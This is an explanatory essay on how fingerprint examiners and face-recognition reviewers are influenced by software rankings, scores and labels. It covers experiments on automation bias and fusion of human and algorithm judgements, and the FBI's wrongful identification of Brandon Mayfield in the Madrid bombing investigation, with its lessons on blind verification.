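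An average can also hide large differences between examiners. One participant made most of the false identifications in the 2022 test, and without that person the rate would have been about 0.1 per cent or lower. In the earlier test, five of the 169 examiners made all six false identifications. In both tests, most examiners made none, but each saw too few non-matching pairs to show that their own rate was close to zero. Ulery and colleagues make this point about their own participants.

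In their written comments, most of Koehler and Liu's examiners who made a false identification had noted no important difference between the prints. A smaller group had seen a difference but dismissed it as an unimportant artefact. Skitka set out to separate these two failings, but Koehler and Liu tested examiners on chosen pairs, so a misleading rank did not cause the errors here.

As with the software's candidates, the share of an examiner's identifications that are wrong depends on how many of the comparisons involve true matches. In the 2011 study, 99.8 per cent of identifications were correct, but 59 per cent of the comparisons involved true matches, compared with 3.3 per cent on Dror and Wertheim's lists. With the lists' mix, the 2011 error rates would make about 1 identification in 15 wrong. This overstates the risk in casework, because candidates far down a list are usually easier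 to exclude than the difficult pairs in the 2011 test. Dror and Wertheim's examiners made about 1,330 correct identifications, so roughly 1 identification in 28 was wrong if all 49 false ones are counted, and about 1 in 110 if only the 12 are.

### Whether examiners should trust the first candidate

An examiner could reasonably defend paying most attention to the first candidate. Dror and Wertheim accept that most AFIS hits come from the top of the list and that concentrating there may save time. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, imagine an accurate system that ranks 95 per cent of hits first. They warn that examiners using it might skip the lower candidates, but that may be a sensible risk for someone with limited time.

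The 95 per cent figure counts only searches that produced a hit, but an examiner needs to know how often the first candidate is correct across all searches. In a test reported by CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre based at Iowa State University, the source of every test print was in the database but appeared among the top ten candidates in only 41.7 per cent of searches. Even if the source had ranked first in 95 per cent of those searches, the first candidate would have been the wrong person in about 60 per cent of all searches. The share is likely to be higher in casework, because some offenders have no prints on file.

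The examiners in that test made no false identifications, and when AFIS returned the true match, they missed it only twice. Examiners can therefore work from a ranked list without making false identifications, but a test of 373 prints is too small to measure an error rate as low as 0.1 per cent.

The rank is still useful evidence if the examiner counts it only once. Suppose 40 per cent of first candidates are the true source, which gives starting odds of 2 to 3. The examiner then finds ridge detail with a likelihood ratio of 300, which raises the odds to 200 to 1. If the high rank makes the examiner more confident, an ambiguous smudge may look like a corresponding ridge ending. If the ratio then seems to be 3,000, the odds become 2,000 to 1. The extra factor of ten comes from the rank, which the starting odds already included.

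A detective or juror makes the same mistake by treating the software's ranking and the examiner's opinion as two separate pieces of evidence when the first has influenced the second. The two would overlap even if the examiner ignored the rank, because both the software and the examiner rely heavily on the same minutiae. A print that the software selected for its similarity should therefore meet a higher standard than one from a suspect police found by other means. Dror and Wertheim looked for guidance on raising that standard and found none from the profession's standards group, its main association or the dozens of laboratories they examined.

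### Hiding the scores and shuffling the list

A laboratory could hide the rank so that it doesn't influence the examiner. Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch national police, whose criminal biometric system Riemen manages, are considering removing the scores and shuffling the candidates. Removing the scores alone would achieve little, since the order of the list would still show which candidate scored highest. Dutch examiners already work without the candidates' names, and they must complete and lock their analysis of the latent print before they see a candidate's print.

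Gibb and Riemen do not estimate how much time shuffling the list would add or how many matches examiners would miss as a result, and they call for more research. The number of comparisons gives some idea of the time. Some laboratories let examiners stop once they have made an identification. If the match nearly always comes first, they usually need one comparison, whereas on a shuffled list of 20 they would need 10.5 on average. Shuffling adds no comparisons when the list contains no match, or when the laboratory requires examiners to check every candidate. It could still slow them down, because they would no longer know which candidates they could dismiss quickly.

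The evidence on missed matches is mixed. In Dror and Wertheim's first experiment, examiners missed 26.2 per cent of matches listed first and about 28 per cent of matches across all four positions, a difference well within chance. In the second, shuffling raised the odds of a miss by about 47 per cent, which implies that the miss rate rose from roughly 21 to 28 per cent. In the third, shuffling made no significant difference. The shuffled lists in these experiments still showed scores, which now belonged to the wrong prints, and the examiners had no reason to think that the order was random. The extra misses may therefore have come from a misleading ranking rather than the lack of a ranking. Dror and Wertheim thought it "far from clear" that laboratories should randomise the order, because nobody had weighed the bias that ranking causes against the help it gives.

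A laboratory could avoid most of the extra work by having one examiner search the ranked list and another do the formal comparison without seeing the chosen print's rank or score. The Dutch system already divides the work similarly. After an examiner records a hit, two others each analyse the latent print and compare it with the candidate without seeing the other's conclusion. Both can still infer that a colleague considered it a match, because the print has reached their queue.

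## How scores, labels and list length affect people who compare faces

Many face search screens show a similarity score beside each candidate, so a reviewer can rely on the software much as a fingerprint examiner can rely on an AFIS ranking. Stewart and Kukucka tested this in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (August 2025) by giving lay people lists that contained only innocent candidates, with scores assigned at random.

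### Random scores and a supposed criminal record

The 149 participants compared a surveillance image of an armed robber with photographs of three men who looked somewhat like him. A mock software screen showed "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84 for the three men. Participants rated how closely each man resembled the robber, from 1 to 7, and then picked one as the robber or answered that none of them was.

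In a separate task about another robbery, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with biographical details to test for contextual bias. They described one man, chosen at random, as having convictions for similar crimes, another as having been in prison during the robbery, and a third as a former member of the US Coast Guard.

| Detail shown with the candidate | Average similarity rating | Share of all choices |
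|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The last column covers only the participants who picked somebody, 110 in the score task and 84 in the other task. The scores changed how similar the faces looked but had no detectable effect on whom participants accused. The supposed criminal record changed the similarity ratings less, yet the man who had it received about half of the accusations. Even the man with a perfect alibi received 22 of the 84, perhaps because some participants noticed that he had been in prison but not when he was there.

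About 74 per cent of participants picked an innocent man in the score task. The scores may have contributed to this by persuading people that one of the three must be the robber, since even the lowest score was 84. But no comparison group saw the same faces without scores, so the participants may just have been bad at rejecting strangers who somewhat resembled the robber. In the other task, 57 per cent picked somebody, but the faces were different, so comparing the two results doesn't show whether the scores had an effect.

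The effect on the ratings may have come from the order of the faces rather than their scores, because the man with the score of 98 always appeared first and the man with 84 always appeared last. Real searches also list candidates in order of score, and the experiment cannot show whether an agency would need to hide the scores or the order.

Stewart and Kukucka also cannot rule out that scores affect choices. They recorded only 110 choices, so the true share going to the man with the top score could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 43 per cent. The comparison between scores and criminal records is also weak, because all the faces in the score task were white and all those in the criminal-record task were Black, while 69 per cent of the participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to compare, and bias tends to have more influence on hard comparisons. Many participants also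 paid little attention. Only 21 made fewer than two mistakes when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true, and such inattention usually makes an effect look smaller.

The result for criminal records fits an earlier experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe. In 2009 Charman and colleagues asked mock investigators to compare four suspects with a computer-generated composite of an offender's face. The investigators thought the suspect whom two eyewitnesses had supposedly identified looked most like the composite, although the researchers had chosen that suspect at random.

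A face search's candidate list also lacks the fillers used in a good photo array, who are people the police know to be innocent. A witness who guesses will often pick a filler and reveal the mistake, but any choice from a candidate list produces a suspect. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding known innocents to the list, such as lookalikes who died before the crime, and hiding the scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision.

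### How visible the software's errors are

Reviewers have little need of a score when they can see at a glance that two faces differ. Edakoth and colleagues measured how often untrained people can see that difference in pairs of faces that four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. The 801 reviewers saw no score, label or other output from the software, so the results measure how hard the errors are to spot, without any influence from automation bias.

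Each reviewer judged 12 pairs of faces, nine of which showed different people. The researchers chose the highest-scoring false pairs within three ranges of the false match rate, so these were the most difficult in each range. Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false pairs from the loosest range and 21 per cent of those from the strictest. The share of errors they missed therefore more than doubled, while detection fell from about 92 to 79 per cent. The researchers write in their discussion that detection fell by "more than half", which does not match their own figures.

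The same reviewers accepted only 67 per cent of the true matches, which were also difficult. Dividing 67 by 21 gives a likelihood ratio of about 3 for an untrained reviewer's opinion that a pair from the strictest range shows the same person. If a candidate's odds of being the offender were 1 to 100 beforehand, the reviewer's agreement would raise them to about 3 to 100. At the loosest setting, the ratio is about 8.

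Reviewers also found some algorithms' errors harder to spot than others', even though the algorithms were about equally accurate. At the strictest setting, the published measures imply that reviewers accepted about 17 per cent of the false pairs from two algorithms, 24 per cent from a third and 29 per cent from a fourth. Each figure depends on only three pairs of faces, so one unusually difficult pair could account for much of the gap. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that before buying an algorithm, agencies should consider how well reviewers catch its errors, but an agency would need many more pairs to make that comparison.

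Police reviewers may do worse than these volunteers, because the study's photographs were all sharp, frontal and evenly lit. The volunteers may also have become wary after seeing three false pairs for every true one. They judged one pair at a time, whereas a police search usually returns a list.

### Longer lists and closer lookalikes

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists of faces like those that Australian passport officers check for fraud. Cognitec software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight that most resembled each applicant. On half the lists, the researchers replaced the weakest match with the applicant's previous passport photograph. They shuffled the faces so that a face's position did not reveal how the software had ranked it.

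In the first experiment, 36 students with no time limit answered correctly on 45.1 per cent of lists for adult applicants, 41.1 per cent for adolescents and 39.0 per cent for children. A correct answer meant finding the applicant or, if the applicant was absent, picking nobody. Ageing made the task harder, since an adult's two photographs were taken almost ten years apart on average. But ageing cannot explain why students also did badly on lists without the applicant, where the only possible error was picking a stranger. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the size of the database, which let the software find very close lookalikes.

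A list of eight candidates is short by police standards. In 2018 Heyer and colleagues gave lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates to Australian government staff whose job was comparing faces. According to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), longer lists led the staff to pick more wrong people and to find the right one less often. The paper also notes that the list had 243 candidates in the case of Robert Williams, whom police in Michigan wrongly arrested. The examiner chose the candidate ranked ninth rather than simply accepting the software's top match.

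A longer candidate list increases the chance that a reviewer will find an innocent person convincing. Suppose this happens 2 per cent of the time for any given innocent candidate. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one convinces the reviewer is 18 per cent on a list of 10, 64 per cent on a list of 50 and 87 per cent on a list of 100. Real figures would rise more slowly, because candidates further down look less like the probe. Based on Heyer's results, agencies that request long lists, as Michigan's did, may also lose some of the benefit when reviewers overlook the right person.

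Better software does not make the reviewer's task easier either. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* also describes a study by Clothier and colleagues that compared lists from older and newer algorithms. People using the newer lists found the right person less often when that person was on the list, and picked an innocent person more often when the right person was absent.

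### What a "same person" label does

Some systems give the reviewer a verdict instead of a score. An airport gate, for instance, may report only that a traveller matches the passport. A detective who receives one photograph from a colleague is in a similar position, because the colleague's choice works as a label.

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces with labels from an imaginary system that was right 60 per cent of the time, wrong 20 per cent of the time and undecided for the rest. People were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even when the researchers told them to ignore it. Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces.

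Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested that explanation with 376 volunteers. After excluding 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrities, they analysed answers to 12 difficult pairs. Some volunteers saw no labels, some saw labels supposedly from a computer, and others saw labels supposedly from a person. The researchers labelled each pair "same" for half of those who saw labels and "different" for the other half, so the labels carried no information.

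Volunteers wrongly accepted 25 per cent of the non-matching pairs labelled "same" and 17 per cent of those labelled "different". Volunteers who saw no labels accepted 19 per cent. Volunteers also accepted more of the true matches when the label said "same" (72 per cent) than when it said "different" (66 per cent).

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before answering "same". Howard and colleagues found no significant drop in the volunteers' ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, which distraction should have reduced. In Skitka's terms for automation bias, the volunteers seem to have kept looking but given too little weight to what they saw. If so, telling people to look more carefully may not help much.

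In this experiment, labels from a person and labels from a computer had almost exactly the same effect, although 18 per cent of volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces and only 8 per cent distrusted a computer's. A colleague's opinion could therefore mislead a reviewer as much as a computer's label.

*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that an algorithm's decision influenced people more when the faces they compared were masked. Dark or blurred surveillance images, which also show less of the face, could have the same effect.

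### Better with software, but worse than the software

A misleading label does harm, but most labels from good software are correct. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) measured the overall effect in five experiments with 608 people. Participants first judged 84 pairs of faces alone. They then judged another 84, half of them true matches, and most participants could see the software's answers for these. The researchers based the answers on a real algorithm, but it made no mistakes on the test, so they reversed some of its answers to create errors. In most of the experiments, they reversed the answers closest to the algorithm's threshold.

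| Software's accuracy | Condition | People alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Label only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Label and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Told the software's accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Not told its accuracy | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |
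| 54.8% | Told the software's accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Not told its accuracy | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Accurate software improved people's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, but they were still 7 to 14 points less accurate than the software alone because they overruled many of its correct answers and accepted some of its mistakes. Poor software did not measurably reduce their accuracy, even when they did not know how poor it was, so they were not following the labels blindly.

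The experiment with errors on easy pairs raises the most serious doubts about relying on human review. At least 89 per cent of people had judged each of those pairs correctly without help. Carragher and Hancock expected participants to catch the errors and outperform the software, but accuracy on these pairs fell when the label was wrong.

In a follow-up, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 participants each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, then could change it after seeing the software's label, which was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. They gained most when they had seen the faces for only 2 seconds, because they had more mistakes to correct and changed their answers more often.

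On the pairs that the software got wrong, however, accuracy fell by 31 to 45 per cent of its starting level. When participants had been guessing, they switched to the software's answer on 30 per cent of pairs if it was right and 33 per cent if it was wrong. When they had been certain, they switched on 6.7 per cent of pairs, whether it was right or wrong. These percentages are only a rough guide because they include pairs on which the participant already agreed with the software. Still, they suggest that people switched because of their own doubts and had little sense of when the software was wrong.

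The comparison with the software alone does not show that police would do better without reviewers. In these tests, half the pairs were true matches, and the software could answer "different". A police search with no threshold always returns candidates, so someone has to be able to reject the entire list. The experiments suggest that an untrained reviewer may not do this reliably.

### Whether a score is better than a label

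A score could help reviewers by showing them when the software's answer is uncertain. Carragher and Hancock found no significant benefit from adding a score, but they let participants answer only "same" or "different". Mueller, Hancock and colleagues allowed six answers, from definitely different to definitely the same, in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024). They made only 16 of their 160 pairs mismatches, to imitate a border where few travellers carry somebody else's passport, and the software was right about every pair.

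One group of 54 people saw a score from 0 to 1 and knew that anything above 0.5 counted as a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but nobody got every pair right, although they could have done so by copying the software. The people who saw only labels became more inclined to answer "match" and made more errors on the mismatches. Their confidence also rose as much on pairs near the threshold as on clear ones. Among the people who saw scores, changes in confidence closely followed the score.

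Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing reviewers a score rather than a bare label, while Stewart and Kukucka advise hiding scores. The two teams studied different situations. Mueller's scores separated matches from mismatches perfectly, so people who paid more attention to them were bound to do better, whereas Stewart and Kukucka's scores were random. Scores in a police search are better than random but imperfect, because innocent lookalikes can also score highly. In that setting, a score near the threshold may be a useful warning, while a high score is more likely to give false reassurance.

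The proportion of true matches also differs. Most of Mueller's pairs matched, which encourages people to answer "match". Nearly everyone on a candidate list is innocent, and a reviewer who learns this from experience might come to favor "no match" and miss offenders. A detective who sees only the one face a reviewer passed on may still come to expect a match.

### Novices, reviewers, examiners and super-recognisers

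Most of these experiments used members of the public, so trained staff might do better. White and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by giving the passport lists to 48 untrained people, 24 facial reviewers who checked such lists in their daily work, and 7 facial examiners who investigated suspected fraud. Everyone had 18 seconds per list.

The untrained people were right on 47.6 per cent of lists, the reviewers on 48.1 per cent and the examiners on 69.1 per cent. The examiners were especially good at avoiding false positives. Their error rate was 25 percentage points lower than the untrained group's when the applicant was absent, and they picked the wrong face 20 points less often when the applicant was present. But they were no less likely to say that nobody matched when somebody did. They were still wrong on nearly a third of lists, and their average is imprecise because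 it comes from only seven people.

Experience alone did not seem to help. The reviewers had worked for the passport office for between 2 months and 26 years, and those with longer service were no more accurate. People who check candidates rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong. Mueller and colleagues cite similar results for notaries and supermarket cashiers, who matched faces no better than untrained people. They cite one exception, a group of German passport officers who outperformed novices, although officers with longer service did worse.

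White and colleagues could not tell whether the examiners' advantage comes from training, feedback from colleagues or natural talent. Stewart and Kukucka describe the benefits of training as small and inconsistent. They also cite a 2023 Government Accountability Office finding that only 5 per cent of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

Talent clearly matters, since individual passport staff scored anywhere from 20 to 85 per cent. Howard and colleagues report that super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, are better than most people at telling similar faces apart and require more resemblance before accepting a difficult pair as a match. Both traits should reduce false positives. White and colleagues recommend testing people to select staff, and Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification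 with specialist teams*, turned the passport lists into a test for selecting reviewers.

Accurate examiners can still be biased. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2019 study by van den Eeden and colleagues in which misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it influenced students. They call for research on whether training makes people who use face recognition less prone to bias.

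### Combining judgements made separately

People who see the software's answer first tend to do worse than the software. Accuracy can be higher when the reviewer and the software compare the faces independently and someone then combines the two results. This method, called fusion, was almost perfectly accurate in an early study that Fysh and Bindemann describe.

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, worked out when fusion helps. They used two earlier tests in which people rated how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. One test had 84 pairs and 73 participants, including students and forensic face examiners. The other had 20 pairs and 184 participants, among them examiners, reviewers, super-recognisers and students. They rescaled the algorithm's scores to match the human ratings, then averaged the two. On a scale where 5 means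 certainty of a match, a person's 4 and the algorithm's 2 give a combined rating of 3.

Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

| Who judged the faces | 84-pair test | 20-pair test |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Every person combined with the algorithm | 0.962 | 0.944 |
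| Only people of similar accuracy combined with it | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Two people paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| Two people in the best available pairings | 0.973 | 0.961 |

Combining a person's judgments with an algorithm's helps most when the two are about equally accurate, because their errors partly cancel out. If one is much less accurate, it mainly adds mistakes. In the 84-pair test, the combination beat the algorithm alone if the person's accuracy was no more than 0.092 below the algorithm's, so a person who scored 0.86 could help an algorithm that scored 0.947. But when the researchers combined everyone with the algorithm, about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the algorithm alone. In the 20-pair test, the combinations did worse on average.

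The third row of the table comes from a rule that combines a person's answer with the algorithm's only if the difference in their accuracy is below a cut-off, and otherwise uses the algorithm's answer alone. Phillips and colleagues tested the rule on the same people they had used to choose the best cut-off, so the result is probably better than it would be for other people. The best cut-off was 0.188 in the 20-pair test, twice as large as in the other test, so an agency could not rely on either figure. It would have to test its own staff and software on images like those in its cases.

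Fusion is also harder to apply to a police search than to a pair of photographs. Averaging the reviewer's rating with the score that put the candidate on the list would count some of the same evidence twice. People and software also tend to struggle with some of the same faces, which limits how much each can correct the other's errors. Carragher and Hancock found that people often missed the true matches to which the algorithm gave low scores, although the link was weaker for pairs of photographs showing different people.

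Two people can gain from the same method without software. In the 20-pair test, participants working alone averaged 0.796, and randomly chosen pairs of participants averaged 0.874. The members of each pair had rated the faces independently.

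## Why a second examiner may repeat the first one's error

Two people who rate a pair of faces separately can correct some of each other's mistakes. In ACE-V, however, the second examiner often starts from a colleague's conclusion. The FBI's false identification of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, shows how little the second examiner's agreement can then add. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reconstructed the case in a 2006 report.

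### From a bag in Madrid to a cell in Portland

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations, and sent images of latent prints to the FBI through Interpol. According to the report's chapter *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's latent print units, searched one of the prints against databases covering more than 47 million people. The search of the criminal file returned 20 candidates without names. Mayfield, whose prints were on file from an arrest as a teenager, ranked fourth.

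Green decided that the print was Mayfield's and, following the unit's usual practice, did not compare the remaining candidates. A second examiner verified the match on 19 March, and agents had Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance that afternoon. They secretly searched his office and home but found nothing that tied him to the bombings. They also found no sign that he had travelled to Spain, so they considered whether he had used a false name or touched the bag in the United States.

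The Spanish police reported on 13 April that their comparison was negative. The FBI sent Michael Wieners, a unit chief, to Madrid to explain its reasoning, and the Spanish examiners agreed to look again. Before they finished, reporters began asking about an American suspect. The FBI feared Mayfield would flee and arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, a person whose testimony a court wants to secure. Officials did not think they had enough evidence to charge him. For the first week, the jail kept him in a segregation unit where prisoners spent 22 hours a day locked in their cells.

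On 19 May, a court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI's identification. The same day, the Spanish police announced that the print came from Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield the next day, after two weeks in custody, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May. In November 2006 the government settled his lawsuit for $2 million and a formal apology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$2 million, apology settle FBI fingerprint error case*. The Justice Department's *Statement of Tasia Scolinos, Director of Public Affairs* (2006) said that an internal review had found no fault with the prosecutors.

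### Features read back into the latent print

Green's coding for the database search recorded how he interpreted the latent print before he saw Mayfield's. *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* compared that coding with his later markings and with Daoud's prints.

Green had marked seven minutiae for the search, four as ridge endings and three as splits. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed all three splits to endings, changed one ending to a split, and moved another ending by one ridge. Each change brought the latent print closer to Mayfield's. Daoud's prints later showed that four of the five original markings had been correct.

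He also found new features. A week after the search, his chart showed 15 points shared by the latent print and Mayfield's print. Ten matched real features on Daoud's finger, at least in position, but the FBI examiners had misread the type of seven of those ten. The other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger. They lay in blurred or ambiguous areas, and none was among the seven Green had marked before the search.

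The FBI examiners also relied on details smaller than minutiae, such as pores and dots between ridges. Wieners found one pair of dots "very persuasive". The dots appeared in the Army's rolled print of Mayfield's finger, but not in the flat impression on the same card or in the prints from his arrest. None of these details matched Daoud's print either.

The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. The ten similar points were real and extremely unusual for two different people, and they convinced Green that he was probably looking at a match. He then used Mayfield's clear print to interpret the unclear parts of the latent one. A feature found this way is not evidence, because the examiner would have found a different one for a different candidate. As an invented example, if each matching feature multiplied the odds of a common source by five, five features read back from the known print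 would inflate those odds by a factor of 5⁵, or 3,125.

The upper left part of the latent print did not match Mayfield's finger at all. Green explained this away as a second touch, possibly by another person. But the ridges ran consistently across the gap between that part and the rest of the print, and the pressure looked the same, which suggested a single touch.

Mayfield ranked fourth in the software's results, so Green had not simply accepted its first choice. But a panel of outside experts convened by the FBI thought the power of the database match and the pressure of a famous case had led him to expect a match. The Inspector General gave more weight to the resemblance between the prints, noting that Green had searched seven other Madrid prints under the same pressure without identifying anyone. The two explanations are compatible, because the size of the database made such a close resemblance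 more likely. A panel member who had spent 14 years on a certification board recalled 25 to 30 erroneous identifications, all but one of them from computer searches. This pattern is consistent with large databases producing more close resemblances, but it doesn't give an error rate because nobody counted the correct identifications.

### What each confirmation added

By the time the case collapsed, several people had looked at the match.

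| Who looked | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Wieners, unit chief | Viewed the prints on Green's screen, later discussed them with Green and the verifier | Agreed |
| John Massey, retired FBI examiner | Formal verification, knowing Green's conclusion | Agreed |
| Two other FBI examiners | Brief informal looks | Noticed differences but did not finish |
| Another unit chief | Checked the format of the report | Approved it |
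| Kenneth Moses, court's expert | Compared the prints, knowing the FBI's conclusion | Agreed |
| Spanish police | Compared the prints, then had three teams re-examine them | Disagreed |

Only Massey had added a full comparison in support of Green by the time of the original identification, and only Moses had added another by the court hearing. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his review and that he had not done a complete examination when the FBI made the identification, but the affidavit for Mayfield's arrest still listed him as having verified it. The two informal reviewers came closer to catching the error. One was worried by the upper left area and did not believe there had been a second touch, but he ran out of time and may have mentioned his concerns only in passing.

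What influenced Massey is harder to establish because he declined to be interviewed and left no notes. Colleagues described him as independent-minded, and he waited for Mayfield's original ink prints before deciding. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence that knowing Green's conclusion had biased Massey, partly because Moses, who had no FBI colleagues to please, made the same mistake.

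But Moses also knew the answer he was checking. He is the lead author of the AFIS history, and Mayfield's lawyers chose him from three names the FBI Laboratory recommended. He later recalled that after finding eight matching minutiae, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error is evidence that pressure from colleagues was not the cause, but it doesn't rule out the influence of knowing the answer.

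Wieners had been an FBI unit chief since 2001 and had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Independent examiners should disagree much more often, if only about whether a poor print is good enough to identify. In the test by Hicklin and colleagues, examiners identified only about 63 per cent of true matches. In casework, though, verifiers see only prints that a colleague found good enough, and they may settle some doubts informally. Even so, thousands of identifications without a formal dispute suggest that verification stopped very few identifications.

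The Spanish examiners knew the FBI's conclusion too, so knowing the answer does not force an examiner to agree. They found seven or eight points of similarity but refused to dismiss the differences in the upper left area. They also had reason to be sceptical, because the other suspects were Moroccans living locally and an American seemed out of place. That expectation may have protected them from the error, just as the opposite expectation encouraged it at the FBI.

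When Spain first objected, the FBI asked Green and Wieners to re-examine the prints, and both stood by their conclusion. By then the laboratory had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners conceded that the examiners might have been more sceptical of a match to someone without that background. The Inspector General concluded that the FBI should first have found out exactly why the Spanish disagreed, and then given the prints to an examiner who had not taken a position.

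### What independence is worth

A second opinion adds evidence only if the verifier could easily have reached a different conclusion when the first examiner was wrong. The verifier therefore should not know the first conclusion, see the first examiner's markings, or be able to guess the answer from the request. Verifiers also need to be able to disagree without damaging their careers.

The figures below are invented. They show how often a second examination would fail to catch a false match, assuming an examiner wrongly accepts 1 close non-match in 100.

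| Second examiner | Errors that survive |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 |
| Knows the answer and catches a third of errors | 1 in 150 |
| Blind, but misled by the same prints | 1 in 500 |
| Blind, with completely independent errors | 1 in 10,000 |

The last row multiplies 1/100 by 1/100, which is valid only if the two examiners err independently. That is unlikely, because both are looking at the same deceptive image. For the third row, suppose that 5 per cent of close non-matches are so deceptive that any examiner has a 20 per cent chance of accepting each one, and that nobody accepts the rest. The first examiner still errs once in 100 comparisons (0.05 × 0.2), but every error involves a deceptive print, so a blind second examiner would repeat a fifth of them.

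How often two examiners make the same error depends on the prints. In Hicklin and colleagues' test, no two examiners falsely identified the same pair, so a blind second examiner would probably have caught nearly every false identification. In Koehler and Liu's test, 28 per cent of examiners falsely identified the harder pair. Two examiners chosen at random would both have made that error about 8 per cent of the time, even without knowing each other's answers.

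New evidence avoids this problem better than another look at the same print. A second print from the bag would have tested the FBI's theory about Mayfield better than a fourth opinion on the first. Spanish police found documents bearing Daoud's name after suspects blew themselves up in an apartment, and then compared his fingerprints with those on the bag. His matched both the first print and a second latent print, while Mayfield's matched none of the others.

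### Recording the latent print before seeing a candidate

The simplest protection against circular reasoning is to require examiners to record what they see in the latent print before they look at a candidate print. The FBI did not require this in 2004, and Green's changes did not violate its 11 pages of written standards for the examination. *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses* recommends recording the type and position of each feature, so that an examiner gives less weight to anything noticed only after seeing the candidate print.

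Green's first reading was more accurate than his second, and such a record could reveal that kind of change. But it might not have stopped him, because the coding already existed and he told investigators that he ignored it when making comparisons. A record helps most if the examiner has to justify each change or a verifier reviews the changes.

The main drawback of documenting every stage is the time it takes. The Inspector General warned that the FBI would need many more examiners or fewer cases to do it. Since many database searches identify nobody, the office suggested a compromise in which examiners look quickly at the candidates, then put a promising one aside and finish documenting the latent print. This saves work, but by then the examiner has seen the print that might bias the analysis.

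The FBI has since adopted the stricter order. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that FBI examiners had to complete and document their analysis before viewing any known print, which some other laboratories did not require. Examiners also needed physical evidence, such as misaligned ridges, before they could attribute a difference to distortion. The Dutch police go further by locking the analysis. Both are large national agencies, so their rules are weak evidence of practice in smaller laboratories in 2025 and 2026.

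Linear sequential unmasking, which Dror and other researchers proposed in 2015, extends this order to the rest of the case. The examiner analyses the latent print before seeing the known print, and can then change the first analysis only within limits. Other information comes later, and only if the examiner needs it. Somebody else has to control the file and decide what the examiner needs, which is difficult in an office where one person runs the search, compares the prints and talks to detectives. The FBI and Dutch rules cover the first step, but recording the latent print early does not by itself keep case information away from the examiner.

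Hiding names is easier, but it doesn't always prevent errors. In Mayfield's case, Green made the error even though the candidate list gave him no name. Green's colleagues learned about Mayfield's background later, when they needed to judge the Spanish objection fairly. A laboratory therefore has to keep such details from anyone who reviews a disputed match, as well as from the first examiner. Hiding similarity scores is just as easy but achieves little unless the laboratory also shuffles the candidate list, and the evidence on shuffling is mixed.

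### Blind verification and known wrong answers

The FBI now has two kinds of verification. In the ordinary kind, as the Inspector General described it in 2011, the verifier receives the first examiner's documentation and unmarked photographs, and so knows both the conclusion and which finger to check. This second examination is hardly independent. The laboratory reserves blind verification for the cases with the greatest risk of error, such as those in which examiners compare only a single latent print. Mayfield's case would have qualified for blind verification.

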